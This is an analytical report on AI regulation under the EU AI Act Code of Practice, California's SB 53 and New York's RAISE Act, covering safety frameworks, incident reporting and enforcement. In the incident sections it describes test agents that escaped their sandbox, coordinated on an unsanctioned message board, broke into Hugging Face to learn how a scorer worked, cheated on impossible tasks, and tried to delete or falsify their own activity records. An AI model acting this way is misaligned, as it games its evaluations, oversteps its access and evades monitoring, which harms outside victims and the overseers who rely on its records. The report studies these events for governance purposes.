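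The AI Office does not have to approve the report before release, so the Code isn't a licensing system. A signatory that the Office considers to be acting in good faith can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, as long as it provides the main justification without delay. For its most capable models, a signatory must normally update the report every six months, and sooner if something such as a serious incident undermines the justification.

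The eighth commitment requires clear responsibilities, adequate resources and a "healthy risk culture" within the company. A company can partly meet the requirement for clear responsibilities by assigning risk monitoring to a senior executive who does not also run research or product development. The ninth commitment requires companies to report serious incidents to the AI Office.

Only the tenth commitment deals with publication. Signatories must publish summaries of their framework and Model Reports "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". They can remove sensitive commercial information, and they needn't publish a summary for a model that counts as similarly safe or safer. The chapter does not specify who decides whether publication is necessary. Presumably the company decides first, and a company that prefers not to publish could argue that the AI Office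 already has everything it needs.

### One threshold under two regimes

Suppose a developer wants to set a threshold for cyberattacks. It writes that it will add safeguards to any model that "meaningfully increases" what an attacker can do.

Under California's SB 53, that sentence would partly cover the topic of capability thresholds. The law does not require the threshold to be measurable.

A signatory to the Code would also have to say how it measures the increase, perhaps by the share of simulated networks that the model breaks into. It would have to set a threshold that the model had not yet reached, describe the safeguards it would apply at that point, and estimate when the model would reach it. It would give the AI Office its justification for all of this, along with the test results and samples. But the company could still set the threshold at 30% of the networks or at 90%, and the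 public might learn only that it had set one.

The Code is therefore closer to management-based regulation, in which the regulator prescribes the planning process and can read the results, than to a transparency-only law. The chapter requires much more than disclosure, and much of the disclosure it requires is confidential. The two regimes could complement each other for large developers subject to both, since California requires publication and the Code requires detail. But neither requires a company to use the same document for both purposes, so it could write a full framework for the EU regulator and a less detailed one for its website.

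Officials may also be able to read the results without being able to check them. In November 2026, several civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell raised this problem in a letter to EU leaders. According to the summary in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), they wrote that the most demanding obligations rest on developers' own declarations and that the EU should build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. This matters especially for the risk tiers, because an official who can't rerun an evaluation is in a weak position to tell a company that its threshold is too high.

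### Who signed

The Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The safety rules affect fewer companies than that, because the Safety and Security chapter is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models. Signing that chapter requires nothing of many of the others at present.

Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must show that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties by what the European Commission calls "alternative adequate means". When it signed in July 2025, xAI praised the Code's safety part but called the copyright part overreach and said other provisions would harm innovation.

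Meta is the most prominent developer not to sign the Code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, announced the decision in July 2025, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. The second complaint has some basis, since the Code includes much that Article 55 doesn't spell out, such as forecasts and random samples. Meta still has to satisfy Article 55 and persuade the AI Office that its own method does so. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not among the signatories either.

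### Enforcement since August 2026

The Act's rules for general-purpose models began to apply on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. During that year, the AI Office said it would treat signatories that had not yet fully implemented the code as acting in good faith. Models already on the market when the rules began to apply have until August 2, 2027 to comply, but models released since then do not get this extra time.

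On August 2, 2026, the Commission gained the power to demand information, evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines, as Stan (2026) explained in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million, while California's maximum is $1 million per violation. Signing the Code doesn't rule out a fine, but Latham & Watkins noted that the AI Office will consider a company's commitments under the Code when setting the amount.

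According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the Office also has a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, Alessandro Abate of Oxford as lead scientific adviser, and a secure channel through which people who work with developers can report violations. The Office has held a workshop on what makes outside evaluators qualified and independent, the subject of the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. The workshop's conclusions could matter a good deal because the Code leaves the meaning of "adequately qualified" fairly open.

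The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told reporters that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, but she did not name the companies, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

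By then the Office had more urgent incidents to deal with. Over the summer, OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. On September 11 Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told the press it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

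Both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). Uuk reported that the Commission asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment and security in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. These questions go well beyond whether a company has published a framework, and SB 53 gives Cal OES no comparable power to ask them.

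Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. According to Stanciuc (2026), *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, the Commission would confirm only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. It had not publicly opened a formal case against either company or fined either one.

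Lawyers have questioned whether the AI Act covers either incident, because it exempts research activities and both incidents happened during testing. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed the Code, which seems to support that view because it commits signatories to managing systemic risk "along the entire model lifecycle", including development before release. But the Commission's power to impose fines comes from the Act. If the research exemption covers the incidents, the Commission cannot punish the companies even if they broke that commitment.

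## Which incidents must developers report?

The American state laws require developers to report very few incidents, because in most cases someone must already have died or been injured. The EU's rules cover more kinds of harm, but lawyers disagree about whether they apply to models that a company is still testing. That disagreement became urgent in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. The following month, a California official said the break-in fell below the state's reporting threshold.

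Incident reporting duties for general-purpose AI are new. As of July 2025, only China and the EU had them, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025).

### Critical safety incidents under the state laws

SB 53, as reproduced by AGORA, defines a critical safety incident as any of four things:

1. unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft, "that results in death or bodily injury";
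2. harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
3. a developer's loss of control over its model, if this causes "death or bodily injury";
4. a frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

New York's amended RAISE Act repeats this definition. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) notes that the Illinois law does too.

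The parts on stolen weights and loss of control apply if even one person is injured. But if a thief copies the weights of a dangerous model and has not yet hurt anyone with it, the developer does not have to report the theft. The part on catastrophic risk applies only after a catastrophe, which officials would presumably learn about without the developer's report. Only the part on deception covers a warning sign that comes before any harm, and the incident must meet all of its conditions.

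New York's original bill of June 2025 was broader. It would have required developers to report a model autonomously doing something no user had requested, even if nobody was hurt, as long as the incident gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm.

### State deadlines and what the public sees

In California, a frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must also tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Read literally, the 24-hour rule applies only to events that already meet the definition of a critical safety incident. If a developer learned that thieves had taken its model and planned to use it to kill someone the next day, SB 53 would not clearly require the developer to alert anyone.

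New York has the same 24-hour rule but otherwise allows only 72 hours. Under the text published by the New York State Senate, the 72 hours begin when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, so a company can't gain time by leaving its investigation unfinished. California's reporting period starts on "discovering" an incident, which gives a company that investigates slowly more time to report.

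Both states accept a short report. Each state's reporting form must cover the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but doesn't have to.

Developers and members of the public can submit reports to California through a confidential portal, described on Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page. The agency must review reports from developers and may review those from the public.

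Both states exempt incident reports from their public records laws. The public will get at most a yearly summary of anonymised, aggregated information, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York. CalMatters (2025) reported that even the copies California passes to legislators and the governor may have redactions for what companies call trade secrets. If no event has met the definition, California's first summary could be empty, and readers could not tell whether developers had no such incidents or failed to report them.

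### Serious incidents under the EU rules

Article 55 of the AI Act, in the copy on SpringLex (2024), requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office "without undue delay", and to national authorities where appropriate. DLA Piper (2025) quotes the definition of a serious incident: an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to any of these:

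- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU obligations intended to protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

This is much broader than the Californian definition. One death qualifies, no matter how the system contributed to it, and so might a large leak of personal data or serious damage to a company's computers. The definition is also vague, and DLA Piper observed that the Act leaves many of these terms undefined or loosely described. The Commission's draft guidance on serious incidents does not clarify them for frontier developers, because it concerns Article 73 of the Act. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025) explains that Article 73 is a separate duty for high-risk AI systems.

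The Code of Practice sets firmer deadlines for its signatories. They must send the AI Office a first report within two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death, and 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. Each period begins when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, and the company must report even if it only has a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm. It must then send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

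The Act's definition has no category matching the Code's cybersecurity tier. A company that signed the Code may therefore have promised to report a break-in that the Act would cover only if it led to one of the listed harms.

In November 2025 the Commission published a reporting template, which Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents* describes as a way to show compliance with Article 55. Filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The reports go to officials, and neither the Act nor the Code requires the AI Office to publish them.

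| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief | "Without undue delay"; 2, 5, 10 or 15 days under the Code |
| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | No separate deadline |
| Recipient | Cal OES | Office within the DFS | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate |
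| Public sees | Yearly anonymised summary from 2027 | Yearly anonymised summary from 2028 | No required publication |

### What happened at Hugging Face

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The company had detected and stopped the intrusion itself and, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), reported it to law enforcement. Five days later, OpenAI announced that the attackers were its own agents. OpenAI had been running an internal test of how well its models could hack, with some of their usual safety filters switched off, and the agents had left the test environment without being told to.

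The most detailed outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent two staff members to OpenAI with a researcher from Redwood Research, another nonprofit. They found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, which began on July 11 and wound down the next day. Many of the agents had received impossible tasks and were looking for ways to cheat. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked.

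OpenAI has said that it learned of the attack only after Hugging Face's announcement, according to HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026). But it had seen warning signs before then. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Anselm Küsters of the think tank CEP draws on a talk by OpenAI staff at the Black Hat security conference. Küsters recounts that OpenAI had already found an earlier message board and shut it down, but that a model that was still running rebuilt the arrangement within two days, and the attack followed.

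METR could not determine what OpenAI should have done with those signs. OpenAI limited the inquiry to June 26 through July 13 and excluded its own response. It could also redact non-public information, though METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing that mattered to METR's conclusions except where the report noted it. METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. Its counts are approximate because the investigators had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable.

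### Why California required no report

At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, said the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. A spokesperson later told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". In Mission Local's account, neither of them said which part of the definition the incident failed to meet.

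Three parts of the definition clearly don't apply. Nobody stole a model's weights. Losses fell far short of the $1 billion threshold in the definition of catastrophic risk. OpenAI lost control of its agents in the ordinary sense, but SB 53 counts loss of control only if it causes "death or bodily injury", and the agents injured no one.

The part on deception is harder to apply. SB 53 excludes only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deception aimed at the developer's controls. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, so KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* overstated the exclusion when it reported that the law expressly excludes that kind of safety evaluation. Arnold and Llerena also thought that the incident arguably fell outside the exclusion.

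They were less sure in July that the agents had deceived anyone, because public accounts did not show whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. METR's report provided evidence that the agents had tried. They extensively researched how to alter or delete records of their own activity, and about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained small falsified passages. OpenAI could reply that the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer rather than its staff, but the records belonged to OpenAI, and people who monitor agents rely on such records.

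Whether the incident had to be reported therefore probably depends on the words "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena considered this the hardest condition to satisfy, since the incident caused limited financial harm and was far from causing mass casualties. But SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk specifically mentions models that conduct cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight or evade their developer's control, and hundreds of agents had just done both. The statute doesn't explain how to measure an increase in risk, or whether the baseline is what the developer already believed or what the public knew.

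Cal OES gave its view 16 days before METR published. The agency's conclusion that the incident "did not meet the threshold" is a reasonable reading of the text, but the later evidence makes the case closer than that wording suggests. Senator Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that he believed his vetoed SB 1047 would have covered the incident. New York's law did not apply because it does not take effect until January 2027, and its identical definition would raise the same problem.

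An event can be unlawful even if SB 53 doesn't require developers to report it, and that November California sued OpenAI over the break-in. The state also lost little information without a report, because on July 21 OpenAI voluntarily posted at least as much as it would have told Cal OES in confidence on SB 53's short form.

### Why the EU answer depends on the market

European Commission officials told reporters at the end of July that OpenAI and Anthropic had privately informed the Commission of their incidents before announcing them (Foo, 2026, for Reuters). One official added that the Commission would see whether it needed "to follow up more formally". The notice doesn't prove that OpenAI had a duty to give it, because a company can also inform a regulator out of courtesy or caution.

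Whether it had one depends first on the harm. The break-in killed no one, and Hugging Face is not obviously critical infrastructure. The harms most likely to qualify are "serious harm to property" and, if the agents reached personal data, a breach of rules that protect fundamental rights. When OpenAI made its announcement, KQED reported that it was still unclear whether the agents had taken customer or partner data. The break-in fits more easily into the Code's tier for serious cybersecurity breaches, and OpenAI had signed the Code.

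The larger dispute is whether developers must report incidents that occur during testing. Article 2(8) of the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model is "placed on the market" or put into service. Küsters argues that this exemption probably puts the incident outside the reporting rules, because the model was unreleased and the evaluation was internal. He also reads Article 55 as applying only to developers of models already on the market.

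His account leaves out GPT-5.6 Sol, one of several models that METR found the agents ran on. DIGITAL SME's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* points out that this model had already been released in Europe and that its developer had a duty to report serious incidents. The exemption for activities before a model is on the market does not fit a released model well. OpenAI might answer that a version with its safety filters off was different from the product it sold.

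Two other passages support a duty to report. Recital 115, an explanatory passage that helps courts interpret the Act, covers serious incidents caused by "the development or use of the model" (quoted in ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 115 Mandatory reporting of risk events*). And the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) reported that it was unclear how this applies when a model escapes a contained test and affects real systems. OpenAI's agents attacked a real company, although OpenAI did not intend a real-world test.

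Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, concluded that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. Under the wording of the exemption, the same damage to the same victim could be treated differently if every agent had run on a model that OpenAI had never released. A regulator could then no longer use GPT-5.6 Sol as the basis for applying the Act to OpenAI, and would have to rely on the recital, the limits of the testing exemption or a broad view of what it means to put a model into service. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that models kept in-house may still fall under the Act, so even this case is open. But it would be odd for the duty to report an attack to depend on whether one of the models involved had been released.

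### How the other incidents came out

More incidents followed within weeks. The Associated Press's *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) covers those disclosed up to the end of September. Very few seem to have been disclosed because a law required it.

Victims and governments have disclosed some incidents involving OpenAI. Hugging Face disclosed a break-in to its systems before anyone had connected the incident to OpenAI. In Australia, an OpenAI agent got into a public portal for Medicare statistics on June 18. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach after a call with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and said OpenAI had taken too long to reveal it. The portal held aggregate figures, and the government said the agent had not accessed personal information.

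Journalists and researchers have helped bring some incidents to light. Google confirmed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during testing in May, but only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked. Researchers discovered that OpenAI agents had occupied a dormant German-language wiki for two months and written about 18,000 posts there, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The research lab Transluce reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack the website of the US Education Department's civil rights office.

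Developers chose to disclose several incidents themselves. The day before it explained the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI disclosed that another unreleased model had escaped its test environment and posted on the code-sharing site GitHub. Anthropic announced on July 30 that its models had hacked three organisations during tests, and Meta disclosed a similar case about a week later. OpenAI later reported that its agents had used several US government websites in unexpected ways, but it found no evidence that the agents had compromised the sites. In October Anthropic revealed that a model meant to fill in a practice form had instead filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department site. Hoefer (2026) writes in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

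The German wiki is the clearest case of a formal report under the EU rules. The Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed one but would not say when, so outsiders cannot tell whether the company met its deadline or filed only after researchers had found the agents. In the RubyGems case, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had sent no formal report, although the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with the company. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, the Act does not make it entirely clear how serious an incident must be to require a report. OpenAI may therefore have broken the rule, or the incident may not have required a report.

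Voluntary disclosure has worked better than a cynic might have expected, but Fischer and Presta (2026) note in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies decide how, when and what to report. A developer that kept quiet would also be missing from any list like this one. The White House responded to the visa applications by saying that developers must disclose incidents immediately. By November, as Hoefer reported, an official was still designing the process, and the practices that three federal agencies had published were voluntary.

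Older laws may sometimes require reports of incidents that frontier AI laws don't cover. HSF Kramer says British and EU data protection law treats a personal data breach the same way when the attacker is an AI agent. But the duty to report rests mainly on the organisation that held the data, which may not know whose agent attacked it.

### Should near misses count?

A narrow definition has advantages, such as keeping the number of reports manageable. METR has found that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tests. If every such attempt were reportable, a state office could receive thousands of reports of models cheating on coding exercises and might overlook a serious incident. In the July incident, OpenAI's agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files on their main message board in less than a week. Specialists struggled to read them, and an emergency agency with few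 AI experts would have more difficulty.

Incident reports also raise a security concern, because a useful report may describe a weakness that the developer has not yet fixed or explain how a model got past a safeguard. A collection of such reports would attract spies and criminals. Companies might also look less hard for problems if finding them meant paperwork and bad publicity. METR acknowledged that the fear of discouraging future disclosures had influenced some of its editing decisions, though it stood by its conclusions.

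These arguments support sorting reports by severity more than they support waiting until someone is hurt. Arnold and Llerena point out that if only mass damage or deaths trigger reporting, governments will learn little that they wouldn't already know. They favour reporting events that would change officials' understanding of the risks, with fast notice for the gravest and periodic, possibly aggregated reports for the rest. Reports would still need to be kept confidential, but SB 53 already provides for this in the few reports it requires.

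The 2026 incidents also suggest what officials could learn from near misses. OpenAI found and closed one message board before its agents used another to organise the attack on Hugging Face. SB 53 almost certainly did not require OpenAI to tell anyone about the first board, which had hurt nobody. A report might not have prevented the attack, but it would have given an official a reason to ask whether the fix had worked.

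The same outside firm, Irregular, ran the tests behind the Google and Meta incidents. Irregular said the Meta case involved a problem with its test environment that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier. Google's model had hacked its three victims in May. If Google had told a regulator then, and the regulator had warned other developers, they could have checked their own tests months before July. That information would have been useful even if nobody was injured.

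## When does a company break a rule that it wrote itself?

A company breaks its own rule when its safety framework requires an action in certain circumstances, those circumstances arise, and the company does not act. This is hard to prove because the company chose the wording and holds most of the evidence. The duty to follow a published framework under California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and no court appears to have applied it yet. In an early informal test that February, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of releasing a model without safeguards that its framework required. California sued OpenAI in November, but relied on much older laws.

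### What the state would have to prove

Only the Attorney General can enforce SB 53, as the law firm McGuireWoods (2025) explained. A watchdog group, a rival company or a person whom a model has harmed can complain to the Attorney General's office but has no right to sue for the law's penalties. In court, the Attorney General would have to establish four things:

1. The company was a large frontier developer at the time.
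2. A particular document, in a particular version, was its safety framework on that date.
3. The wording of that document required a certain action in certain circumstances, such as extra safeguards once a model reached a capability threshold.
4. Those circumstances arose and the company did not take the action.

The third point is a dispute over what the wording means, and the company has the advantage of having written it. The fourth depends on what happened inside the company. Americans for Responsible Innovation criticised SB 53 for having no mechanism to verify that companies keep their commitments. Without one, state lawyers have to start from what a company publishes, what its employees reveal, or what an investigation finds.

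### The ban on false statements

A company can also break SB 53 by making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its compliance with its framework (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*).

A company that skips a test its framework requires, and says nothing about it, has broken only the duty to follow the framework. If it also writes in the model's system card that it ran every required test, it has probably broken the ban on false statements too. A company that follows a weak framework perfectly could still break that ban by telling journalists that its models cannot escape its control when its own staff have seen them do so.

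The exception for good-faith statements applies only if the statement was also reasonable. Legislators added this exception to the bill, according to the California Assembly committee's analysis. The duty to follow the framework has no such exception. A company that honestly and reasonably misread its own framework might therefore escape liability for saying that it had complied but still be liable for failing to comply.

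A commenter on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objected that the ban encourages companies to avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all. That seems right for interviews and blog posts, which are optional, but it is less of a worry for system cards, because SB 53 requires large developers to summarise their risk assessments there.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

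OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in early February 2026. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first model to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk in the company's Preparedness Framework. Within days the Midas Project, a group that tracks AI companies' safety promises, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by launching the model without safeguards that the framework required (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

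The argument is about one row of a table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the row for models that reach the High threshold for cybersecurity. Its last column lists the safeguards that OpenAI will require, including "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment". These safeguards protect against a model that works against its developer, for instance by deceiving staff or sabotaging research. The column attaches no other condition to this requirement.

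In the column beside it, which describes the risks, OpenAI warns that models able to evade its monitoring could undermine its control of every other risk "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction.

The Midas Project read the table as requiring the misalignment safeguards for any High model. OpenAI read the words about autonomy as a condition on that requirement. In a note in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), published with the model, OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" that its wording was "ambiguous" and could give the impression that every High model used internally needed the safeguards. It said it had meant to require them only for models that also had long-range autonomy, and it promised to make this more explicit in future versions.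 A spokesperson told Nolan that OpenAI was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53".

OpenAI's reading has some support in the text. The safeguards column is headed "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines", which suggests that each safeguard addresses a risk in the column beside it. The misalignment safeguards most naturally match the risk that mentions autonomy. Even *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an analysis written before the dispute, listed misalignment safeguards as a consequence of High cybersecurity capability but qualified this with "probably".

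Other readers saw no ambiguity. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me" and that OpenAI should have either updated its plan before the release or admitted that it had not followed it. Gallagher's article for the Midas Project, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, reports that the commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler agreed. Their reading is more natural, though a judge could reasonably disagree. Someone using the table as a checklist would find the safeguard listed as a requirement, with no condition next to it.

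A separate table in the Preparedness Framework is inconclusive. In its row on long-range autonomy, OpenAI says it will require a report on misalignment safeguards if a model is High or Critical in any of the framework's main risk categories. Taken literally, that would cover GPT-5.3-Codex whether or not it had long-range autonomy. But it would also cover the earlier GPT-5 models that OpenAI treated as High for biology, which makes the literal reading less plausible. The column is also headed "Potential response", which doesn't sound like a firm promise.

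Even on OpenAI's reading, someone has to decide whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI's spokesperson said that the model had shown none in "proxy evaluations" and that internal experts had confirmed this. But OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that it had no robust tests for this ability. The card also reports mixed results. OpenAI wrote that the model's performance in simulated networks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", but the outside testing firm Irregular found that the model solved none of the challenges in a set of multi-stage attack scenarios. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not rule the ability out, especially because an earlier, less advanced model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

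That uncertainty would probably help OpenAI in court. The Attorney General would have to prove that the condition was met, and a company without a good test for an ability will not have produced the evidence that a model has it.

The safeguards themselves are less disputed. OpenAI was monitoring its staff's use of the model after the fact, not in real time. It conceded in the system card that this would not be adequate for the kind of safeguards report its framework describes. The state would still have to show that OpenAI's internal use was "large-scale", because the disputed words concern internal deployment, not the public release that prompted the complaint.

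Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that drafted it. A similar rule would make it much harder for a company to defend itself by arguing that its own safety framework is ambiguous. But a safety framework is not a contract with the state, and it is unclear whether a court would apply such a rule when the result is a penalty.

The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing California's laws, including those on AI, but would not confirm or deny an investigation. No official finding or penalty appears to have followed. Gallagher pointed out that no independent body exists to settle such a dispute before a company releases the model.

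### A second dispute, over "Critical"

The same framework came under scrutiny again in July, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Several safety experts said the models involved appeared to have reached Critical, the framework's highest level for cybersecurity (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...*). OpenAI had promised to "halt further development" at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards.

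A model qualifies as Critical if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, said "a plain reading" suggested that the models were Critical. But he accepted that the phrase "of all severity levels" made this debatable, because the agents might not have exploited the most serious kind of flaw. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about whether the models were Critical and said it was carrying out a review.

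Johnston also returned to the February dispute. He said OpenAI had excused itself then by saying that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy, but the models that attacked Hugging Face clearly had it, "so where are the safeguards now?" Their autonomy removes the company's main reason for not applying the safeguards to them, though it doesn't show that OpenAI was wrong about the earlier GPT-5.3-Codex.

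The promise about Critical models may have had an effect the following month. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI said that an upcoming model, Astra, had reached a critical threshold and that it had paused some internal work on the model until it could put stronger security controls in place. The company described the improvements to its security standards as "substantial engineering work". It seems to have followed its own rule even though doing so was burdensome, but an outsider can't easily tell whether pausing "some" work satisfies a promise to halt further development.

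### Which document is the framework?

Even a clear breach of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework might not violate SB 53's duty to follow a framework. By May 2026 OpenAI had published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it names as its framework under California law and as the public summary of its EU framework. OpenAI describes the Preparedness Framework as its own approach to the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond what the law requires.

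It is unclear which document had legal force when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex. Nolan wrote in February that the commitments in the Preparedness Framework were legally binding, but in July she called the same document a voluntary commitment. OpenAI's reported defence in February was about the document's wording, not its legal status, though the company may just have preferred that argument.

The choice of document could decide a case. The Frontier Governance Framework defines its top tier for cyberattacks in almost the same way as the Preparedness Framework defines Critical, but it omits OpenAI's promise to halt development. Instead, OpenAI writes that it may approve a model for further development and internal use where the remaining risk is acceptable. A state lawyer could argue that this implies a duty to stop where the risk is unacceptable, but would have to prove what OpenAI's acceptable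 level was. The Frontier Governance Framework also has no equivalent of the disputed sentence about misalignment safeguards.

The state could reply that the law might cover the older framework too, because OpenAI writes in the newer document that the two "together describe" its practices. The state could also cite the ban on false statements, which covers anything a developer says about managing catastrophic risk, wherever it says it. If OpenAI knowingly told the public that it applied a safeguard when it did not, calling the document voluntary would not be a defense.

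Anthropic also splits its commitments between two documents. According to Gallagher, it published a Frontier Compliance Framework shortly before SB 53 took effect. That document defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them, while the more detailed commitments stayed in Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped that policy's core promise to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds. If only the compliance document counts as Anthropic's framework, dropping the promise could not have breached the company's duty to follow its framework.

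### What California alleged in November

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over the Hugging Face break-in and related incidents. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and its public nuisance law, which protects rights that a community shares. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) lists the same two claims. Neither the caption nor the complaint's introduction mentions SB 53, so the state appears to have brought no direct claim under it.

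A plaintiff could still use SB 53 indirectly. The Unfair Competition Law covers "unlawful" practices, which lets plaintiffs sue over violations of other statutes, so the state could argue that breaking SB 53 was one such practice. A private plaintiff who had lost money might try the same argument, even though SB 53 itself gives them no right to sue. Nobody seems to have tested this.

The complaint's central claim about OpenAI's public statements is that they gave false reassurance. In its introduction, the California Attorney General describes the statements by their content:

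- OpenAI put appropriate safeguards in place throughout the development of its products.
- It monitored its models robustly.
- It tested them in secure research environments, or sandboxes, strong enough to stop them breaking out and causing damage.
- It ran experimental tests "under strict control and with constant oversight".

The state alleges that these assurances misled customers and the public, because OpenAI knew that its models could behave deceptively and destructively, tested them with protections removed, and ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". This is close to accusing OpenAI of breaking a rule it wrote itself, though the introduction does not identify the policies.

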